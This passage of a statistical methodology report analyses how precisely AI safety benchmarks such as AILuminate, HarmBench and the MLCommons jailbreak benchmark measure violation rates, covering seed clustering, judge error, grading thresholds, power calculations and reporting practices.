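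These figures make violation rates look less stable than they are. One different label in 20 is enough for a request to count as unstable, and changes in opposite directions cancel when an analyst averages over requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common of the five labels 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the changes were only between refusal and partial compliance. With two labels instead of three, the average share of unstable requests over all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on how Larsen classified partial compliance.

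Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt in most settings, and more at high temperatures. This is sensible for deciding whether a model is safe on a particular prompt. For estimating a category's violation rate with the same total number of answers, it is usually better to use more prompts with fewer answers each.

Zhou and colleagues found no such instability at a temperature of 0. Two models answered each of the 370 original requests five times, and no request changed from safe to unsafe (95% interval: up to 1%). In Larsen's study, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests changed label at that temperature, depending on the model. The results may differ because Larsen's models were smaller, or because Zhou and colleagues counted only changes from safe to unsafe.

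The judges' settings are another likely reason. Zhou and colleagues set their judge's temperature to 0, while Larsen left Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default of 1. Larsen checked requests for which a model had given five identical answers at a temperature of 0. Claude labelled the identical answers inconsistently for 1 of 643 such requests to Llama and 9 of 154 to Qwen 2.5, so the judge alone explains the instability of at least 9 of Qwen's 81 unstable requests.

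Larsen also found that copyright requests were the least stable, with 89% of them falling below 80% agreement, and that self-harm requests were the most stable. The copyright result fits Zhang's finding but doesn't independently confirm it, because both studies used requests from HarmBench.

### Changing the answer format or the scaffold

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, which is software that calls the model several times to complete a task. Gringras ran six models on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in total. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user, and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

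The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance in individual results, and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. The average effect of scaffolds was small, but the effects varied widely between models. The map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score on the flattery benchmark by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging over the models would make map-reduce look almost harmless on that benchmark.

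Map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing on the parts, so Gringras ran a separate experiment with 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Safety scores were 19.6 points higher in open-ended form on the flattery benchmark and 4.8 points higher on the bias benchmark. The experiment can't show whether the models behaved more safely, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones. Adding questions in either format would make that format's score more precise but wouldn't reduce the gap.

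Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient, which measures how well the models' order would hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks. It was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 (useless) to 0.879 (very good). The interval is this wide despite the 60,112 answers because the calculation compares only five models (the sixth lacked valid results for one benchmark). Asking those five models more questions would do little to show how much models in general differ.

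This uncertainty carries over to a D study. Gringras projects that eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise the coefficient to 0.51. If the true coefficient is 0 because the models don't differ in overall safety, adding benchmarks won't raise it. If it is 0.879, the existing design is good enough for most purposes, and the same proportional reduction in error would raise the coefficient to about 0.96. The projection therefore can't show whether the larger design would be worth running.

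The coefficient varied widely under other reasonable choices of data. It was 0.58 without the flattery benchmark and 0 before Gringras excluded faulty records. This instability is another reason to plan a hazard category around its standard error.

### Which facet matters most

The next table puts the main results on a common scale, with the running example's standard error for comparison.

| What changes | Effect on a model's score | Do more prompts reduce it? |
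|---|---|---|
| Seed questions (100 prompts from 20 seeds) | Standard error of 4.0 points | Yes, if they use new seeds |
| Judge model | About 3 points between judges | No |
| Judge's instructions | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 8.8 points, depending on the model | No |
| Form of every request | From −12.1 to +5.9 points | No |
| Multiple-choice or open-ended format | About 5 to 20 points on three safety benchmarks | No |

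The experiments consistently show that repeating identical prompts is rarely the best way to improve an estimate of a violation rate. They also show that a facet, such as the scaffold or the prompt's wording, can matter a great deal even when its average effect is small. Scaffolds affect some models in opposite directions, and different rewordings make different requests fail. Researchers who test only one model or one judge can easily miss this variation or mistake it for a general effect.

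The studies disagree more about wording, partly because some tests have no judge. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score and wording for 2.7%, so adding questions is clearly the right way to reduce the variance there.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) estimate that wording accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's individual answers on similar tests. That variance includes cases where a rewording helps on one question and hurts on another, and many of these effects cancel in the average score that Messing analysed. Their rewordings also included typing errors and stray characters, and they ran each prompt only once, so any randomness in the answers counts as an effect of wording.

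The choice of rewordings can matter just as much. Messing left out a fifth version of the MMLU instructions, which didn't tell models to answer with a letter, because many of the responses to it were cut off. Including it and scoring those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

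## How many prompts published benchmarks use, and what they report

The running example has 100 prompts per cell, which is convenient but not typical. Published safety benchmarks range from 22 prompts in a hazard category to more than 27,000, and the larger totals often come from a fairly small number of original requests.

### Four designs

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes the closest real counterpart to the running example, with seven hazard categories and the same three personas. Experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, such as "make a bomb", and combined them with 32 templates to make 43,090 prompts. The templates could turn one fragment into a request for instructions, a statement of intent or a plea for approval. The self-harm category has typical and vulnerable users, and the other six have typical and malicious users, so the design fills 14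 of the 21 possible category-persona cells.

AILuminate, which replaced it, has 1,000 official prompts in each of 12 categories, split about evenly between its two personas. The benchmark has since reached version 1.4, and MLCommons lists it in English, French and Chinese, but the prompt totals for each language appear unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues say that suppliers could write some prompts as variants of a seed, provided the variants were not essentially the same prompt, but they don't say how many seeds there were. One supplier's account, Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*, describes a "golden set" of 200 expert prompts used as examples for human writers and for a language model generating prompts at scale. Prompts that imitate the same example may produce similar results even if nobody would record them as sharing a seed.

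*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) crosses hazards with attacks instead of personas. The team chose 24 seed prompts for each of 11 hazard categories and sent them to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. The published results cover 11 of the 12 attacks.

HarmBench has 400 text prompts, with 22 to 100 in each of its seven categories, according to Zhang's study of judge instructions. Each prompt is a separate request, and none was written as a rewording of another.

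| Benchmark | Hazard categories | Prompts per category | Personas | Prompts per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5 (2024) | 7 | 1,810 to 27,250 | 3 | 720 to 26,530 |
| HarmBench (2024) | 7 | 22 to 100 | None | Not applicable |
| AILuminate v1.0 (2025) | 12 | 1,000 | 2 | About 500 |
| MLCommons Jailbreak v1.0 (2026) | 11 | 24, plus attacked versions | None | Not applicable |

### How precise these designs are

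The next table gives the half-width of a 95% interval for one model at a violation rate of 8%, first treating all prompts as independent and then with a ρ of 0.3. For version 0.5, each sentence fragment counts as a seed and the templates are fixed. The AILuminate rows use a guess of five wordings per seed. The jailbreak row assumes every seed went through all 11 reported attacks.

| Category or cell | Prompts | Seeds | Independent | ρ = 0.3 |
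|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.5, self-harm | 1,810 | 90 | ±1.2 points | ±3.4 points |
| v0.5, self-harm, vulnerable users | 1,090 | 55 | ±1.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| v0.5, non-violent crimes, malicious users | 1,810 | 85 | ±1.2 points | ±3.4 points |
| v0.5, hate, malicious users | 26,530 | 65 | ±0.3 points | ±3.6 points |
| AILuminate, one category | 1,000 | 200 (assumed) | ±1.7 points | ±2.5 points |
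| AILuminate, one cell | 500 | 100 (assumed) | ±2.4 points | ±3.5 points |
| HarmBench, copyright | 100 | 100 | ±5.3 points | ±5.3 points |
| HarmBench, general harm | 22 | 22 | ±11.3 points | ±11.3 points |
| Jailbreak v1.0, one hazard, no attack | 24 | 24 | ±10.9 points | ±10.9 points |
| Jailbreak v1.0, one hazard, attacked | 264 | 24 | ±3.3 points | ±6.5 points |

(Intervals this wide at a rate of 8% would really be lopsided, so the largest half-widths only indicate scale.)

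The hate cell in version 0.5 is the clearest case of a misleading prompt count. It has almost 15 times as many prompts as the cell for non-violent crimes and malicious users, because the designers also inserted the names of many protected groups into the templates. But it has fewer fragments, so at the same ρ its estimate is slightly less precise. A ρ of 0.3 may be too high here, since "how do I" and "I once" prompts are less alike than two rewordings of one question. At a ρ of 0.1, both cells have half-widths of a little over 2 points, so the hate cell's extra 24,000 prompts still add little precision.

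Uneven cell sizes also affect category scores. In version 0.5, malicious users account for 97% of the hate prompts but 72% of the prompts for non-violent crimes. If a model is less safe with malicious users, this difference alone will raise its pooled rate of unsafe responses for hate relative to non-violent crimes. Averaging the persona rates with the same weights in every category would avoid this.

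MLCommons also offers a demonstration test with a 10% sample of the AILuminate practice prompts, or about 100 prompts per category and 50 per cell. At a rate of 8%, the half-widths for independent prompts are 5.3 and 7.5 points. If the sample was random, clustering widens these only slightly, because few seeds will have contributed more than one prompt. With five wordings per seed in the full set, the design effect in the sample is about 1.1. For a reduced prompt set, a random sample of prompts is therefore preferable to one that keeps whole seeds with all their wordings.

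### The uncertainty that MLCommons publishes

Version 0.5 reports the reference model's violation rate in each category, from 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes, but gives no intervals. The results section reports that many models responded less safely to malicious or vulnerable users than to typical ones, but gives no rates for individual cells. MLCommons warned readers not to treat the version 0.5 grades as meaningful signals of safety.

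It also checked the automated judge, whose errors matter more than the missing intervals. Human annotators labelled 1,320 answers, disagreeing with 302 of the judge's 660 "unsafe" verdicts and finding 88 unsafe answers among the 660 it had passed. Because the judge passed 95.2% of all answers, it could have missed far more unsafe answers than it caught. Applying both error rates to the full set suggests that about 15% of answers were unsafe, compared with the 4.8% the judge flagged. This estimate is rough because the annotated sample overrepresented answers from less safe models.

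AILuminate 1.0 publishes an error band, which can span several grades. Ghosh and colleagues calculate it from the judge's rates of false "safe" and false "unsafe" verdicts, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a Q&A on version 1.1, says that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements. Using many prompts does limit the impact of random errors, but not the impact of a judge being consistently too strict or too lenient.

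MLCommons probably has the data to compute a clustered interval, because it required suppliers who generated prompts from a seed to submit the template and an explanation. It could also measure sampling error directly, though noisily, by comparing each model's scores on the practice and official sets, which are two random samples from one pool. This comparison would underestimate the error if different wordings of the same seed ended up in both sets, because those seeds would affect both scores similarly.

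Maple and colleagues are stricter in the jailbreak benchmark, withholding each model's results by hazard category because they can't yet attach adequate margins of error. Their judge exceeds its target error rate and returns only yes/no verdicts, so a margin would cover only sampling error. They also list reusing 24 seeds per hazard as a limitation.

The arithmetic supports that decision. Across all models, the violation rate rose from 11.1% without attacks to 18.7% with them, an increase of 7.6 points. For a single model and hazard, a rate of 11.1% estimated from 24 prompts without attacks has a margin of error of about 12.6 points, which is larger than that increase. Comparing the same seeds with and without attacks should cancel some of that error, but it cannot be relied on to cancel most of it.

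Even whole-model results need careful interpretation. Three of the five larger models gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, such as models recognising the style of a jailbreak and refusing regardless of the request. Sampling error could also contribute, because with 264 seeds the unattacked rate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points.

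### Grading against a reference model

AILuminate's grades below the top one depend on the ratio of a model's violation rate to that of a reference system. A model is graded "Very Good" at no more than half the reference rate, "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5 times, "Fair" from 1.5 to 3 times, and "Poor" above that. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists several frontier models as "Very Good" or "Good", so the important boundary for them is half the reference rate.

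A fixed half-width in percentage points is of little use for such a grade. An error of half a percentage point will rarely matter when the reference rate is 8% and the boundary is 4%, but it can change the grade when the reference rate is 1% and the boundary is 0.5%.

Let p be the model's true rate, q the reference system's, and c the share of prompts on which both violate. The model earns "Very Good" when its observed rate minus half the observed reference rate is zero or less. With n independent prompts, the variance of that quantity is

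[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/4 − (c − pq)] / n

Suppose the model's true rate is a quarter of the reference rate, well inside the "Very Good" band, and the two systems fail independently. The next table gives the number of prompts needed for the model to be graded "Very Good" on 95% of new prompt sets. It uses a normal approximation, which is rough for such small counts.

| Reference rate | Model's rate | Independent prompts | Five wordings per seed, ρ = 0.3 |
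|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 257 | 565 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 1,069 | 2,350 |
| 0.5% | 0.125% | 4,316 | 9,500 |

AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category are therefore about enough for a reference rate of 2%, if the prompts are close to independent. If the reference system also fails every prompt that the model fails, the requirement in that row falls from 1,069 to about 540, for the same reason that pairing helps when comparing two models. A model nearer the boundary needs far more prompts. With a true rate of 0.8%, which is 0.4 times the reference rate, it would earn "Very Good" on only about 71% of sets of 1,000 independent prompts.

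Ghosh and colleagues expect reference systems to become safer over time and raise the standard for other systems. Each time the reference rate halves, a category needs roughly twice as many prompts to separate the same grades, so 1,000 prompts per category will gradually become too few.

In version 0.5, a few violations can decide a relative grade. The reference model's violation rate for indiscriminate weapons was 0.3%, or about seven violations in 2,290 prompts. Another model needed three or fewer violations to reach the second-best grade. Each fragment that described an activity appeared in about 24 prompts, so a single fragment could have produced all seven of the reference model's violations.

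The choice of reference introduces a smaller error. AILuminate takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the higher of their violation rates in each category. If both models have a true rate of 2% and their errors are independent, the higher of two estimates from 1,000 prompts will average about 2.25%. This makes the grades slightly more lenient than the true rates would, although choosing the best-scoring models has the opposite effect.

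"Excellent" is the only grade that does not depend on the reference. It requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or at most one violation in a category of 1,000 prompts. With one violation in 1,000 independent prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.47%, so a category graded "Excellent" could have a true rate nearly five times the cut-off.

### Kaur's audit of eight suites

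Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated what eight widely used test suites could detect. The calculation uses only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the violation rates. In the main scenario, one model violates on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%.

With a one-sided test, which detects only a change in the expected direction, power to detect that halving ranged from 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts) to 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100 prompts). HarmBench had 18.7% power, and AdvBench (520 prompts) had 22.6%. With a two-sided test, the range would be roughly 10% to 47%. Reaching 80% power requires about 3,680 prompts per model with a one-sided test and about 4,670 with a two-sided test.

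Several assumptions affect how much these numbers say about real comparisons:

- Kaur treats the two models' results as separate samples, although evaluators normally send both models the same prompts. Pairing would reduce 4,670 to about 1,560 if every prompt that defeats the safer model also defeats the other one, and would save nothing if the models fail independently.
- The rates are guesses informed by a sparse literature. If the more dangerous model violates on 8% of prompts instead, half of the suites have adequate power to detect a halving.
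- The suites at both ends of the range don't measure harmful answers at all. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety.
- The main calculations treat prompts as independent. Kaur discusses the design effect separately and notes that with 25 prompts per cluster and a ρ of only 0.1, a suite keeps about 29% of its nominal size.

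Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company that could benefit if people believed existing tests were inadequate. But the main numbers follow from standard formulas, and anyone can check them. They are also more favorable to benchmarks than the company's interest would suggest, and Kaur argues that critics have gone too far in calling safety benchmarks worthless.

By the same unpaired calculation, a two-sided test on a single AILuminate category of 1,000 prompts has about 25% power. The audit bases its headline figures on totals for whole suites, so individual categories usually have less power than those figures indicate.

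### What a clean result can establish

The audit's results are more encouraging for showing that a single model's violation rate is low. Kaur calls it a "false certification" when a model with an unacceptable true violation rate produces no violations in testing. Keeping the probability of this below 5% takes 299 independent prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the eight suites are large enough for the 1% rate, and none is large enough for the 0.1% rate. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no violations on AdvBench 59% of the time.

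These numbers are close to those the rule of three gives, and they increase when prompts share seeds. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.3, the first requirement increases from 299 prompts to about 495, made up of five wordings for each of 99 seeds.

Kaur also calculates how far a result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a reader is deciding between true violation rates of 1% and 0.5%. Finding no violations in 520 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of about 14. Even one violation would still favour the lower rate, because a rate of 1% should produce about five. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, finding no violations cuts the odds by only about a quarter. With 100,000 prompts, the largest number Kaur considers feasible, finding no violations can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is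 half that.

A larger benchmark is the wrong way to measure very rare failures. Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence, including searches by skilled attackers, but only if the evaluator knows how often the same search succeeds on a dangerous model. Trials in these searches are also easy to miscount. An attacker who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer has completed only one trial, which is the most extreme form of clustering. An independent repetition has to start from the beginning.

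### What developers disclose

Kaur also reviewed nine model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the latest from May 2025. Only one result in the nine reports included exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests. None included enough information to judge how strongly the results were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary and plans a fuller one.

The exception is in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. The model's response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. The exact 95% interval for that share is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of them were harmful.

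A user receives one answer, so the share of harmful answers is usually the more relevant rate. If each flagged prompt produced between one and five harmful answers and the other prompts produced none, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. The card says that in one flagged case about half of the sampled answers were affected. If that means two or three of the five, the range narrows to between 5 and 18. Publishing the number of harmful answers for each of the four flagged prompts would have given the exact share.

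Whichever rate an analyst uses, the prompt is the smallest unit that might be independent, and the 328 prompts may not be independent if any of them came from the same seed.

### Software and guidance

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, calculates clustered standard errors if the analyst specifies which field identifies each prompt's cluster, so lack of software is no longer a good reason to omit them. The harder part is recording that field when writers create the prompts, because anyone trying to work out later which prompts share a seed has to guess from the text.

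Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the main statistical practices in NIST's draft guidance on running evaluations. Like Miller, the draft distinguishes variation in a model's answers from the variation that would come from drawing new test items. It also asks evaluators to consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. The Princeton researchers, who study the reliability of AI agents, want NIST to make repeated runs of every item a basic requirement, whereas the draft presents them as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

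The draft splits variation into variation between answers and variation between items. When items share seeds, it also needs to include variation between seeds. Results for individual items help estimate this only if they include seed labels.

Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 fields, several of which, such as the prior odds that a model is dangerous, few developers are likely to fill in. A shorter list would cover most of what a reader needs to interpret a score for a category or cell:

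- the number of violations and the number of prompts, with the number of answers per prompt and how the analyst combined them;
- how many seeds and templates the prompts came from, and the size of the largest cluster;
- a 95% interval, the method behind it, and whether it applies to these prompts or to new ones;
- the value of ρ, and whether the analyst estimated or assumed it, especially when there are no violations;
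- the judge's error rates in that category, measured against human labels;
- for a comparison of two models, the number of prompts on which only the first violated and the number on which only the second did.

Benchmarks with confidential prompts can report clustering without revealing any of the prompts. If every seed has the same number of wordings, it is enough to report how many seeds had no violations, how many had one, and so on. The running example could report that 15 seeds had no violations, three had one, one had two and one had three. A reader can use those counts to calculate the violation rate of 8% and the clustered standard error of 3.7 points.
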